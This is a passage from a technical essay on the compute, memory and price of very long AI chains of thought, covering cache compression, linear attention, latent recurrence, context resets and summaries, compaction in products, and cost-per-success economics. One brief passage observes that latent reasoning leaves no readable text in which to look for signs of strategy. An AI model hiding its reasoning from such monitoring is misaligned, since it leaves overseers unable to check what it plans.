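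The researchers compared ThinKV with PM-KVQ and with KIVI, an older method that stores everything in two bits, on competition mathematics (AIME) and programming problems (LiveCodeBench). The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with ThinKV using a cache of 1,024 tokens.

| Method | R1-Qwen-14B, AIME | R1-Qwen-14B, LiveCodeBench | QwQ-32B, AIME | QwQ-32B, LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
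| Full cache, 16 bits | 53.3 | 47.9 | 73.3 | 55.5 |
| KIVI | 40.0 | 34.6 | 60.6 | 40.8 |
| PM-KVQ | 43.3 | 42.0 | 67.9 | 46.7 |
| ThinKV | 50.0 | 45.8 | 70.3 | 50.5 |

The ThinKV team reported these results, and teams rarely tune rival methods as carefully as their own. Even ThinKV scores two to five percentage points below the full cache here, though it came closer on other models. PM-KVQ's developers claim an improvement of up to 8% over earlier methods with the same memory, which is consistent with the table.

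Quantization alone made one model's chains up to 5.1 times as long. In another test, on GPT-OSS-20B, it left accuracy unchanged at 77.8%, but the extra tokens offset most of the savings, and throughput rose by only 10%. Eviction lengthened chains much less in these tests. This differs from what *Hold Onto That Thought* found, perhaps because its caches were much smaller.

ThinKV sets a fixed budget for its cache, but it probably can't stay within that budget on a very long chain. Ramachandran and colleagues found that deleting a segment completely sends the model into endless loops, so they always keep at least four tokens of each. A budget of 1,024 tokens is therefore full after 256 segments, or about 33,000 tokens. The longest outputs they allowed were 32,000 tokens, just under that limit. Past the limit, either the cache grows again, at one thirty-second of the usual rate, or the software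 has to delete whole segments. Without such deletions, a chain of a million tokens would need at least 31,000 tokens in the cache.

### Recall from a state of fixed size

Linear attention avoids the question of what to delete by never storing tokens separately. In its simplest form, each head keeps a matrix S. For each new token, it adds the product of the token's value and key vectors, and it reads the matrix by multiplying it by the query:

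S_t = S_{t−1} + v_t k_tᵀ,  output = S_t q_t

Linear attention stores earlier tokens in a matrix S, the sum of the outer products of their values and keys. Multiplying S by the query gives the sum of all earlier values, each multiplied by the dot product of its key with the query. Ordinary attention does nearly the same, but it takes the exponential of each dot product, so it can't combine the keys and values in advance and has to keep them all. If keys and values are vectors of 128 numbers, S has 16,384 entries, as many as the keys and values of 64 tokens, and it stays that size however many tokens are added.

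The drawback is that the stored values interfere with one another. If all keys have length one and are perpendicular to one another, a query equal to one of them returns exactly the value stored with it, because its dot products with the other keys are zero. But a space of 128 dimensions has room for only 128 perpendicular vectors. With more tokens than that, each lookup returns the right value plus small amounts of the wrong ones. If keys and values pointed in random directions, the wrong values would add up to about 88 times the size of the right one after a million tokens. The exponential in ordinary attention suppresses this noise, because a key that matches the query only slightly gets almost no weight.

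Practical designs let old content fade or overwrite it so that recent content stays readable. They also use many heads and layers, so the whole model can store far more than a single matrix can. But no design with a fixed-size state can store everything. The pigeonhole argument that Tomlinson and colleagues used for limited attention also applies here. Once the possible texts outnumber the possible states, at least two different texts must produce the same state, and the model can't distinguish them.

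Much of a long chain of thought doesn't need exact recall. A model that has ruled out an approach may only have to remember that it failed. But a proof may depend on the precise form of an inequality from 300,000 tokens earlier, and a slightly wrong version is useless. A few layers of full or sparse attention let the model look up the exact form. This is a good reason to mix the two kinds of layer, as Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5 do, although the compute and memory used by the attention layers still grow with length.

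### Serial steps without tokens

Keiblinger (2025) argues in *Recurrence-Complete Frame-based Action Models* that linear attention and most state-space layers don't make long chains of thought less necessary, even though they update a state with every token. Their updates are simple enough for a chip to combine in any grouping, like the terms of a sum. This makes prefill fast, but it also means that the updates don't add sequential depth, so the model's depth in one pass is still limited by its number of layers.

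Keiblinger tested this on short programs in which each instruction may skip some of the following ones, so determining whether an instruction runs requires working through the earlier ones. Transformers and Mamba, a state-space model, failed abruptly as the programs got longer. A one-layer LSTM, an older type of network whose updates must happen in order, handled much longer programs. These models had to answer without a chain of thought. When a model writes down its intermediate steps, the chain supplies the missing depth whichever kind of attention the model uses, so attention that needs less compute or memory makes a long chain more practical but doesn't replace it.

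Latent recurrence could in principle replace the serial steps of a written chain of thought. The model runs the same block of layers repeatedly on its internal vectors before it produces any output. Each repetition is a serial step but adds no token, so the cache doesn't grow. An earlier approach, Coconut, feeds the model's final vector back in as the next input. This avoids words, but each step still takes up a new position, so the cache grows as usual.

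Chen (2026), in *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer*, tested a single transformer block, with fewer than a million parameters, applied repeatedly. The tasks were deciding whether two points in a graph are connected, evaluating nested logical expressions, and combining relationships described in a text. Accuracy on the graph and logic tasks became almost perfect once the number of repetitions matched the difficulty of the problem, while accuracy on the text task levelled off lower. The block also handled harder problems than any in its training. Models with a fixed number of layers could barely do this on the graph task. They did slightly better than the block on the other two tasks, but had at least four times as many parameters.

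As the number of steps increased, memory use stayed flat and running time grew proportionally. Latent recurrence therefore avoids storing and rereading a chain, but the steps still have to run one after another. Getting a block to run stably for many steps was also difficult. Without a gate that makes each step preserve most of the previous state, accuracy on harder graphs varied between 62% and 76% depending on the random starting weights. In an alternative design where the model determines when to stop, accuracy fell to chance on graphs that needed eight or more steps.

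The intermediate steps are vectors, so nobody can read them like a chain of thought. A billion latent steps would leave no text for Ruthenis to search for signs of strategy. The existing tests are also very small. Chen trained the block with up to 16 repetitions and ran it for a little over 20. The block has one layer, so that run had about half the sequential depth of the 40 layers V4.1-Flash uses to write a single token.

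## Reasoning with a memory of fixed size

The designs in the previous section change the network, but a developer can instead limit how much text the network works from. In bounded-state reasoning, the model writes for a while, the software clears the context, and the model continues from the problem statement and a short text carried over. The chain can grow to any length, but the context never exceeds a fixed size.

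### Why the total becomes linear

Suppose the context has room for C tokens of reasoning and the software carries over m of them at each reset. Every stretch after the first then adds C − m new tokens, so a chain of T tokens needs about T / (C − m) stretches:

total cost ≈ T / (C − m) × cost of one stretch

The computation and memory needed for a stretch depend on C and m, but not on how many stretches came before it. A chain twice as long therefore takes twice as much computation, and its cache needs no more memory. The computation for attention still grows quadratically with the length of a stretch, but stretches don't get longer as the chain grows.

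Llama 3 70B, the example model from earlier sections, needs about 50,000 chip-hours to read the cache over a 60-million-token chain, because the context averages 30 million tokens. If the software caps the context at 100,000 tokens and nearly empties it each time it fills, the average is 50,000 tokens, and the model reads 16.4 GB of cache for each new token. Reading the cache over the whole chain then takes about 83 chip-hours, a six-hundredth as much. For a billion-token chain, the cap reduces reading from 13.8 million chip-hours to about 1,400. The cache needs at most 33 GB, less than half the memory of one H100.

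These figures leave out the cost of carrying text over. If the software keeps half the context at each reset, the average context rises to 75,000 tokens and reading takes 124 chip-hours. The model also has to reprocess the 50,000 carried tokens about 1,200 times, but prefill is fast, so this adds only three or four chip-hours at peak speed. Reading the weights now takes longer than reading the cache, so batching is worthwhile again.

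Premise 2 of Ruthenis's argument is that the compute and memory needed at first grow very fast with the length of the chain. This doesn't hold for problems that a model can solve with a memory of fixed size. Generation no longer slows down as the chain grows, but the week-long wait remains.

### Delethink

Aghajohari and colleagues call their version of this Delethink. A model that reasons this way is a "Markovian thinker", after Markov processes, in which the next step depends only on the present state. In their main set-up, it works as follows:

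1. The model reads the problem and writes up to 8,000 tokens.
2. If it hasn't finished, the software deletes everything except the problem, the first 100 tokens of reasoning (which may contain a plan) and the last 4,000 tokens.
3. The software clears the KV cache, and the model processes the remaining text as a new prompt. It can't reuse the old keys and values because it computed them from text that is now gone.
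4. The model writes up to 4,000 more tokens, and the process repeats from step 2.

With a limit of five stretches, the model can write 8,000 + 4 × 4,000 = 24,000 tokens. It never writes a formal summary. The cut comes wherever the stretch happens to end, so anything the model will need later has to be in the last 4,000 tokens of that stretch.

Reinforcement learning teaches the model to put it there. For each problem, the model writes eight complete chains. A chain earns a reward R of 1 if it reaches the right answer within the limit and 0 otherwise. Its advantage is

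A = (R − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the eight rewards. If two of the eight chains are right, μ is 0.25 and σ is about 0.43, so each correct chain has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The training step makes every token in a chain more or less probable according to this number, in all the stretches, and a clipping rule limits how much one update can change a probability. If the model finds the right answer in the fifth stretch, the tokens at the end of the first stretch also get credit, so training favours endings that the model can continue from.

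Aghajohari and colleagues trained R1-Distill 1.5B this way for 1,000 steps on about 40,000 competition problems. With a limit of 24,000 tokens, it matched or beat the same model trained the ordinary way on three mathematics competitions. It did about as well or slightly better on science questions and programming, which the training didn't cover. A model with ordinary training and a limit of 8,000 tokens did 5.5% worse, so the model trained this way did use the extra length.

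When the researchers allowed longer chains at test time, the model with ordinary training soon stopped improving, but the Delethink model kept improving up to 128,000 tokens. It solved some AIME 2025 problems only with chains of up to 140,000 tokens. After 150 more training steps with a 96,000-token limit, it solved 49% of AIME 2024 with chains that averaged 36,000 tokens.

Part of this advantage comes from the resets themselves. When Aghajohari and colleagues applied them to the ordinarily trained model without further training, its accuracy rose by nearly 4% and kept rising past its old limit. They suspect that a model stops reasoning when its context gets about as long as the chains it trained on, and that frequent resets make it behave as if it always had room left. The effect disappeared when they let the context grow to 16,000 tokens. Some of the plateaus in other studies may also be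 due more to training lengths than to any limit on useful reasoning.

The resets also work on larger models that haven't been trained to use them. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has a context window of 256,000 tokens, did as well when limited to 16,000 tokens at a time as with its full context, but did worse with 8,000. The researchers couldn't afford to train larger models, so the evidence for training with resets comes from a single small model.

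### What the resets save

Delethink makes the model process most tokens twice, once when it writes them and again when the software carries them over. This doubles the work of multiplying by the weights, so Delethink takes more operations than an ordinary chain below about 30,000 to 32,000 tokens. At a million tokens, it takes one-seventeenth as many operations, and the doubled work keeps the reduction from being larger.

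The saving in memory reads is larger. With contexts between 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, the model reads an average of about 6,000 tokens of cache per new token. An ordinary million-token chain requires 500,000, more than 80 times as many. Because of this saving, Delethink was faster even at 24,000 tokens, where it needs more arithmetic. A training step took 215 seconds instead of 248.5. In a later version of the paper, Aghajohari and colleagues report a 70% reduction in cache memory.

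They estimate that training on chains averaging about 96,000 tokens would take 27 H100-months with ordinary training and 7 with Delethink. They extrapolated both figures from the measured time of single training steps. The ordinary run was beyond their budget, and in the Delethink run they carried out, 96,000 tokens was the maximum chain length, not the average.

### When the carried text is too small

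Aghajohari and colleagues tested Delethink on crosswords to find a task on which it would fail. The clues stay in the prompt, but the answers found so far exist only in the model's reasoning, and each reset deletes the older part of that reasoning. They used Qwen3-30B-A3B without training it for resets. With resets, the model did about as well as with its full context on 7 × 7 grids but worse on 14 × 14 grids, especially with contexts of 8,000 tokens.

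The researchers' explanation is that the grid and the filled entries can exceed what the carried text can hold. But a 14 × 14 grid has only 196 squares, so a plain copy would take a few hundred tokens and fit easily. Notes on doubtful answers and rejected candidates may take up more room. The model probably failed partly because it hadn't been trained to copy out the grid before each reset. Training could correct that, but the researchers didn't test their trained model on crosswords.

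Models also differ in how much text they need to carry. With an 8,000-token context, the accuracy of the R1-Distill models barely changed when the carried part shrank from 7,000 tokens to 1,000. Qwen3-30B-A3B did better when it carried more text, on both competition mathematics and programming. With contexts of only 2,000 tokens, the R1-Distill models almost never finished within their budget.

### Learning to summarise

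Delethink carries over whatever the model wrote last. *InftyThink+* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lets the model decide when to stop and what to keep. In each round, the model reads the problem and its latest summary, reasons, and then writes either a new summary or the final answer.

To train the model, the researchers first cut existing chains of thought into segments of up to 6,000 tokens and had another model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, write summaries of up to 1,000 tokens. The model learned the format by imitating these examples. The researchers then used reinforcement learning, allowing up to five rounds per problem and, as in Delethink, giving every token in a chain the same credit. The table compares the result with ordinary reinforcement learning. Scores are percentages of correct answers, and GPQA-Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions.

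| Model and training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA-Diamond | Seconds per AIME 2024 problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B, ordinary | 38.8 | 31.0 | 29.8 | 175 |
| R1-Distill 1.5B, InftyThink+ | 50.9 | 35.8 | 37.5 | 103 |
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary | 50.3 | 38.3 | 47.0 | 571 |
| Qwen3-4B, InftyThink+ | 52.3 | 39.5 | 49.0 | 319 |

Reinforcement learning raised the small model's accuracy on AIME 2024 by more than 21 points, from 29.5%. On the larger model, InftyThink+ was only one or two points ahead of ordinary training, but it saved more than 40% of the time on both models, even though the InftyThink+ models wrote more tokens.

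A second reward cut the time further. A correct answer in round n, out of at most five, received a reward of 1 − ((n − 1)/5)², which is 0.84 in round three. A wrong answer received zero. With this reward, the small model took 58 seconds per AIME 2024 problem and solved 44.0%.

Two experiments by Yan and colleagues suggest that the small model learned to summarise. Before reinforcement learning, replacing its summaries with ones by Qwen3-4B-Instruct raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 29.5% to 32.4%. Afterwards, the same replacement lowered accuracy from 50.9% to 48.4%. Accuracy fell to the same 48.4% when the researchers interrupted the trained model after a fixed 5,000 tokens instead of letting it choose when to summarise.

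### Erasing finished work

A third method deletes text according to the structure of the problem. *PENCIL* (2025) treats a subproblem like a function call in a computer program. The model writes one marker when it starts a subproblem, another between the work and the result, and a third at the end. The software then deletes the work and keeps the result:

context + work + result → context + result

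Suppose the model tests an assumption in a logic puzzle and reaches a contradiction after 300 tokens. Once those tokens are deleted, only the statement that the assumption fails remains. Subproblems can be nested, so a long search can leave very little text.

*PENCIL* proves that a transformer with this rule can simulate any Turing machine efficiently in both time and space. The number of generated tokens grows with the machine's running time, but the context grows only with the memory the machine uses. In earlier proofs, the context had to grow as fast as the running time, which is wasteful because most computations need far more steps than memory.

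A model that deletes its work must recompute any deleted result it needs again. Sung, Hartmann and Zhou (2026) demonstrate this in *Reasoning with Context Management and External Memory* with the knapsack problem, which involves choosing the most valuable set of items that a bag can hold. To solve it recursively, the model considers each item in turn and works out the best value with and without it. Different choices often lead to the same remaining items and capacity. By then, PENCIL may have erased the earlier result, so the model has to solve the same subproblem again.

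The RCMEM system adds commands that write a result to a table outside the context and read it back. Without the table, the number of subproblems can double with every item, reaching up to about a trillion with 40 items. The table limits this number to the number of items times the capacity, which is about 1,200 for 40 items and a capacity of 30.

The measurements are on much smaller problems. The next table shows the percentage of correct answers from a model with 3.17 million parameters.

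| Items | Context window | Ordinary chain | PENCIL | RCMEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 256 tokens | 21.2 | 98.4 | 97.6 |
| 8 | 256 tokens | 0.1 | 93.4 | 96.3 |
| 4 | 512 tokens | 77.6 | 98.4 | 98.8 |
| 8 | 512 tokens | 5.6 | 92.6 | 95.6 |

The ordinary chain fails mainly because it doesn't fit in the context window, so the comparison doesn't show how well it would do with enough room. PENCIL and RCMEM differ only slightly in accuracy. PENCIL is faster below seven items, but RCMEM takes about half as long as PENCIL at ten.

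An external memory can also make a model slower or less accurate. Sung and colleagues tested both methods on a shortest-path algorithm that never solves the same subproblem twice, and RCMEM took about three times as long because of its memory reads and writes. On six-item knapsack problems, a model with 0.4 million parameters solved 58% with no memory and only 28% with one, because it sometimes tried to read values it had never stored. When the software cancelled such reads and let the model compute the value instead, accuracy rose to 68%.

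All these models are tiny except for a fine-tuned GPT-2, a small model from 2019. They also learned from worked examples that had the markers and memory commands in the right places. A program can generate such examples for knapsack problems but not for open-ended research.

### What each method loses

| Method | What remains in the context | What happens to the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Delethink | The problem, the first 100 tokens and the most recent text | Lost unless the model copied it forward |
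| InftyThink+ | The problem and the latest summary | Lost unless the summary includes it |
| PENCIL | Results of finished subproblems, until the larger subproblem ends | The model can work it out again |
| RCMEM | The same as PENCIL | Stored results remain available exactly, but the work behind them is lost |

In principle, a model can always recover lost reasoning by redoing it from the problem statement, but it first has to notice that something is missing. Sung and colleagues point out that mistakes are harder to deal with, because if a summary contains a false conclusion, the model can't go back over the deleted reasoning to find the error. But deletion can also help. Sinha and colleagues found that a record full of errors leads to more errors, and a reset removes mistakes that the model hasn't carried forward.

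Losses add up over a long chain. A 60-million-token chain split into rounds of 6,000 tokens needs 10,000 summaries. If each summary has a 99.9% chance of keeping a certain fact, and the losses are independent, the fact has about a 0.005% chance of surviving to the end. With 1,200 resets, as in the 100,000-token example, the chance is 30%. InftyThink+ allowed only five rounds in training, so a fact had to survive at most four summaries, which has a 99.6% chance at the same rate. Its good results therefore provide little evidence about thousands of resets. Storing a fact word for word in an external file avoids this decay.

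### The limit set by the size of the state

Even a perfect summary can hold only a limited amount of information. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token carries at most 16.6 bits, so a 4,000-token summary carries at most about 66,000 bits, or 8 kilobytes. As with fixed-size states inside the network, different situations can produce the same summary, and the model then can't tell them apart.

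A proof might depend on 2,000 lemmas (intermediate results), each 50 tokens long. The carried text of 4,000 tokens has room for 80 of them. If the model needs the exact form of any other lemma, it must prove it again or find it stored elsewhere. If it can do neither, it can't continue correctly, however long it runs.

*Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025) states the limit precisely. Let s(n) be the length of the context window for inputs of length n, with s(n) at least n. The problems that transformers of fixed size can solve with this window are then exactly those that a Turing machine can solve with memory proportional to s(n), given unlimited time:

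WINDOW[s(n)] = SPACE[s(n)]

One half of the proof shows that the transformer can't do more than a machine that stores the latest s(n) tokens, because those tokens are enough to compute the next one. The other half shows that the transformer can imitate such a machine, though it may write around s(n) tokens for each of the machine's steps. Leaving aside constant factors, a computation with a million steps and 10,000 memory cells would take 10 billion tokens, or about three years at 100 tokens per second. *PENCIL*'s construction avoids this overhead.

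Even unlimited running time therefore can't make up for missing memory on every problem. If its choices involve no randomness, a model with a fixed-size state must eventually return to an earlier state, and from then on it repeats itself. This need not happen in practice, because there are so many possible texts of 4,000 tokens. Names such as "infinite-horizon reasoning", from the full title of *InftyThink+*, describe only how long the model can run.

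*Position* (2026) argues that many claims about the power of transformers don't account for fixed memory. To be Turing-complete, a single fixed system must be able to compute every computable function on inputs of any length. Many proofs instead let the context window or the numerical precision grow with the input, which in effect uses a different model for each input size. A real model has a fixed window, so its power depends on the software that manages its context.

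Storage outside the context removes the limit if it can grow and the model can find what it needs in it. At about four bytes per token, the plain text of a billion-token chain takes up only roughly 4 GB, compared with 328 TB for its KV cache on the example model. Retrieval is harder than storage because it requires information about whether a relevant note exists and where to look for it.

### Compaction in products

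AI companies already use a form of bounded-state reasoning in products. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, by default compacts its context before reaching 272,000 tokens, although the GPT-5.6 models accept 1.05 million. Senior OpenAI employees have publicly advised against raising this limit. Anthropic's equivalent, Claude Code, supports a million tokens by default with the Claude 5 models.

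The two companies' prices differ in the same way. Above 272,000 input tokens, OpenAI charges twice as much per input token and one and a half times as much per output token, while Anthropic's prices stay the same. Each new request in a long session includes the earlier context, which the provider charges for at a reduced rate. If that context grows from 100,000 to 900,000 tokens, the charge for it rises ninefold at Anthropic and eighteenfold at OpenAI.

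Epoch AI connects this to the steeper rise in waiting times it measured for OpenAI's models. If the trends continued to 10 million tokens, another 10,000 tokens would add 0.13 seconds to the wait for Claude Sonnet 5 and 2.2 seconds for GPT-5.6 Sol. A provider whose costs grow linearly with context length could leave more of the history in the context, while one whose costs grow quadratically would do better to use compaction and external memory. This is more a thought experiment than a forecast, because the measurements end at around a million tokens.

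A model that uses compaction may still be able to use a longer context. The programmer Simon Willison cites OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra on a test of finding eight pieces of information in a long text. The model scored 100% on texts of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% on texts of 512,000 to a million. However, finding a passage is easier than reasoning with everything in the context.

OpenAI also trains its models with compaction. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* explains that its models write private reasoning before each reply or tool call, and that this reasoning stays in the conversation history until compaction. OpenAI uses this setup in training, ChatGPT and Codex, so its models have had practice at continuing from a summary, unlike the Qwen3-30B-A3B model used in the crossword test.

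The article is about a benchmark harness, the software that connects a model to a test. This harness discarded the model's private reasoning and cut off the oldest part of long conversations. OpenAI found that this helped explain why GPT-5.6 Sol had trouble learning as it went along.

### Two scores for the same model

The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark consists of unfamiliar games without instructions. The model has to explore each game, work out its rules and goal, and then play it well, so it relies on what it remembers from earlier moves. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two results for GPT-6 Astra.

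| Harness | What it carries forward | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Notes that the model chooses to keep | 62.7% | $26,000 |
| Provider Adapter | The model's hidden reasoning, with compaction of long conversations | 99.9% | $19,000 |

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that the weights were the same in both cases. The 37-point difference is therefore good evidence that how software manages a model's memory can determine whether the model succeeds. Better memory also made the test cheaper, perhaps because the model didn't have to work out the same things again.

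The Provider Adapter both preserves the hidden reasoning and compacts long conversations, and either could account for most of the gain. Outsiders can't read the hidden reasoning, so they can't check what it contributed. Testing whether compaction loses anything would require a run with the complete history. The Standard score is fairer for comparing GPT-6 Astra with models from other companies, because the Standard harness gives every model the same interface.

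Other entrants have used storage outside the context. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026) describes the winning entry in a contest that ran until June. In that entry, a small open model turns the game state into Python variables and works on them by running code. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims a score of 99.95% for Claude Opus 5 with a harness that includes file operations, compared with an official score of 30.16%. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, and the two scores may not come from the same games.

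Games like these suit a small memory. ARC Prize observed that GPT-6 Astra expressed the rules of each game as compact logical statements in its own shorthand. Once a model has worked out a game, it may need to carry forward only a few lines. A research project with thousands of intermediate results may not compress nearly as well.

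## When a long chain is worth its price

A very long chain of thought is worth paying for if the cost per successful result is less than the result is worth and less than a person would charge to produce it. The chain's price and success rate change as models improve. Researchers disagree about whether the newest capabilities are becoming cheaper or more expensive.

### The cost of a success

A customer has to pay for failed attempts too. If an attempt costs C and succeeds with probability p, one success takes 1/p attempts on average and therefore costs

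C / p

*Cost-of-Pass* (2025) compares a model's cost per success with the cost of a human expert. For customer-service tasks, it assumes that a person needs six minutes at $20.59 an hour, so a model is worth using if its cost per success is below $2.06.

A week-long chain of 60 million tokens costs $1,200 at $20 per million output tokens. *PCF All The Way Down* (2026) gives OpenAI's list price for GPT-6 Sol as $10 per million, which is doubled here to allow for a more expensive model. The table compares the chain's cost with that of a software engineer at $120 an hour.

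| Success rate | Average cost of a success | Engineer's hours for the same money | Parallel attempts for at least a 90% chance of a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1,200 | 10 | 1 ($1,200) |
| 50% | $2,400 | 20 | 4 ($4,800) |
| 10% | $12,000 | 100 | 22 ($26,400) |

At a 10% success rate, the chain costs less than the engineer only on tasks that would take the engineer more than 100 hours. A customer who runs the attempts one after another waits ten weeks on average. Running them all at once cuts the wait to a week, but the customer pays for every attempt, including those still running when the first one succeeds.

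Checking the answer also costs money. Lean can verify a proof for almost nothing, but an expert might need a day to find out whether a research report is right. Eight hours of an expert's time at $120 an hour adds $960 to each attempt. At a 10% success rate, that raises the average cost per success from $12,000 to $21,600.

A customer who can't check results needs a model that gets the task right every time. *Claw-Eval* (2026) therefore runs each task three times and divides the total cost by the number of tasks that the model solved in all three runs. One run with Claude Opus 4.6 costs $0.63, but each task solved in all three runs costs $2.67. For GLM 5 Turbo, the figures are $0.11 and $0.58. By the same measure, the $1,200 chain with a 50% success rate would cost $28,800 per solved task if the runs were independent, because all three runs would succeed on only one task in eight.

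Attempts at the same task often aren't independent. A 10% success rate may mean that the model always solves one task in ten and never solves the other nine. The average cost of a success is still $12,000, but a customer with one of the other nine tasks could spend any amount and get nothing. GPT-6 Astra's attempts on Erdős's conjectures were close to this pattern. Including failures, each of the five conjectures it resolved cost about $44,000. No mathematician had found these results, so nobody knows what one would have charged for them, and the buyer has to decide what the answer is worth.

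### What the list price leaves out

A price of $20 per million tokens is for chains of ordinary length. At that rate, a 60-million-token chain would sell for $1,200, but no provider could offer it at that price with full attention on Llama 3 70B, because reading the cache would cost about $100,000 at $2 per chip-hour. Capping the context at 100,000 tokens reduces the reading cost to about $170. The list price is therefore a fair guide only for a chain that works with a limited context or uses a form of attention that requires much less cache reading.

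But limiting the context may lower the success rate. Ord suspects that beyond a million tokens, where compaction begins, a group of agents might become competitive with a single longer chain. However, the agents would also have to rely on summaries, because none of them could read all the others' work.

If the model uses tools, the customer also pays again for the earlier context with each call, at the reduced rate for cached input. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) breaks down this bill for coding agents at the list prices of Kimi K3. Output made up 2.5% to 3.6% of the tokens but 50% to 54% of the cost.

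A similar split could arise on a very long chain. A model that calls a tool after every 1,000 tokens makes 60,000 calls while writing 60 million tokens. If its context averages 50,000 tokens, the provider bills for three billion tokens of cached input. At GPT-6 Sol's rate of $0.20 per million, that input costs $600, as much as the output. If the context averages 500,000 tokens, the cached input costs $6,000, before any surcharge for long contexts.

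This assumes that caching works. In *AutoDataBench* (2026), a test of agents that write training tasks for other models, caching never took effect for GLM-5.3, and its runs cost $746.55. The paper estimates that they would have cost $168.20 with normal caching. It also found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 scored almost the same, but a usable task cost 2.3 times as much from one as from the other.

### Ord's argument that the burden will last

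Ord argues in an October 2025 essay, *How Well Does RL Scale?*, and a November preprint, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, that further progress with reasoning models will depend on spending more each time someone uses them.

On this view, reinforcement learning helps mainly by making longer chains useful. Ord compares Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic's first reasoning model, with Sonnet 3.6, a non-reasoning model from which Anthropic probably developed it. With the same number of tokens, Sonnet 3.7 was only slightly better. Most of the improvement came from its ability to use about 30 times as many tokens productively.

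Customers pay for these tokens every time they use the model. A company can spread the cost of training over all its customers, but if the best results take 30 times as much computation per question, each question costs 30 times as much to answer. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning added only about 1% to the training cost of the first reasoning models, so nearly all the extra expense came from using them.

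The third premise is that more training is a poor substitute for longer chains. When OpenAI announced o1, it published two graphs of the model's accuracy on AIME problems, one against the computation used for reinforcement learning and the other against the computation used for answering. Both cover a hundredfold increase on a logarithmic scale. Accuracy rises from roughly 20% to 80% with more computation for answering, but only from about 33% to 66% with more training. Ord describes the second slope as almost exactly half the first. If so, the same improvement takes twice as many factors of ten, or

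100² = 10,000

times as much computation for training. The rounded percentages give a milder result: at 33 points per factor of 100, a gain of 60 points takes a factor of about 4,300. A later graph for o1 and o3 supports the larger number, since accuracy rose from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in training.

Ord also finds that o3 matches o1 with about a third of the tokens, after roughly ten times as much reinforcement learning. GPT-5 matches o3's performance with about a third as many tokens as o3. The GPT-5 comparison is weak evidence for the rule, because OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much reinforcement learning GPT-5 received, and Ord infers a factor of ten from the rule itself.

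Increasing reinforcement learning was at first worthwhile despite these poor returns, because it started from a small share of training computation. A tenfold increase might raise total training computation from 1.01 to 1.1 times the amount used for pre-training, the initial training on huge amounts of text. Once reinforcement learning and pre-training use equal amounts, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning makes the total 5.5 times as large. A chart that xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that the company had reached this point. Ord concludes that developers can make perhaps one or two more large increases in reinforcement learning, and that later gains will have to come mostly from longer chains.

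### Falling costs

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that reinforcement learning makes longer outputs useful and that customers pay for them at every use. But it doubts that the expense will last, because the cost of a given capability falls so quickly. In April 2025, o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to reach roughly 27% accuracy on FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 needed only about 5 million. These are totals for the whole benchmark, not the lengths of single chains. The token count fell to about an eighth, but the cost fell only to about a third because GPT-5.2's tokens are more expensive.

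At that pace, the same result would become about five times cheaper in a year, which fits Epoch AI's very rough estimate of five to ten times a year. Developers lower the price by training smaller models to imitate larger ones, training models to reason more concisely, serving them more efficiently, and using better chips. If a programming job initially cost $50,000 to do with AI, a tenfold yearly drop would bring the price down to $5,000 after one year and $500 after two.

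Epoch AI warns that the decline it estimates could slow, because models may need a minimum size to act as capable agents. It adds that small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to be more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so the price of useful work may be falling more slowly than the cost of benchmark results. It also considers its earlier study of prices poor evidence on this question, because that study left out reasoning models.

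The factor of 10,000 is also uncertain, because Ord had to read the slopes from a handful of points and OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes. The missing numbers matter less, since Ord later found a version of the graph with relative numbers that confirm the hundredfold range. A better objection is that the slope depends on the training method. In another study that Epoch AI cites, an improved method gained accuracy more than twice as fast as an older one, though at a much smaller scale than o1 or o3.

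In his December 2025 essay *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord had already accepted part of this reply, that capabilities may become affordable some time after they first appear. But he predicted that real applications would fall further and further behind the best measured performance. This can happen even if prices fall fast. If prices fall tenfold each year, a capability that starts out ten times too expensive becomes affordable after one year, and one that starts out a hundred times too expensive takes two. The delay grows if each new capability starts out further above what customers will pay.

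Ord also doubts that customers will pay enough to cover rising costs. A typical subscriber pays less than a dollar a day, and Ord thinks most people might eventually pay about ten dollars. After that one tenfold increase, computation per question could grow only as fast as computation got cheaper. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), Ord adds that no kind of computing growth can sustain progress indefinitely, because steady gains require exponentially growing inputs.

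Businesses will spend much more, at least on work they consider valuable. The median researcher at OpenAI used more than $600 worth of tokens a day in mid-August 2026, and some used more than $7,000, according to IT Masters Mag's *OpenAI gasta $7,000 dólares al día por investigador en tokens*. These amounts use list prices, and OpenAI presumably produces its own tokens for less. They suggest that a $1,200 chain would be affordable for AI research, but they are weak evidence of what businesses whose work earns less could afford.

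### Larger tasks or more spending per task

Ord's December essay calculates an "hourly" cost for AI agents from METR's data. METR measures an agent's 50% time horizon, which is how long a person would need to do tasks that the agent completes in half of its attempts. Ord divides the cost of one attempt at such a task by the number of hours a person would need.

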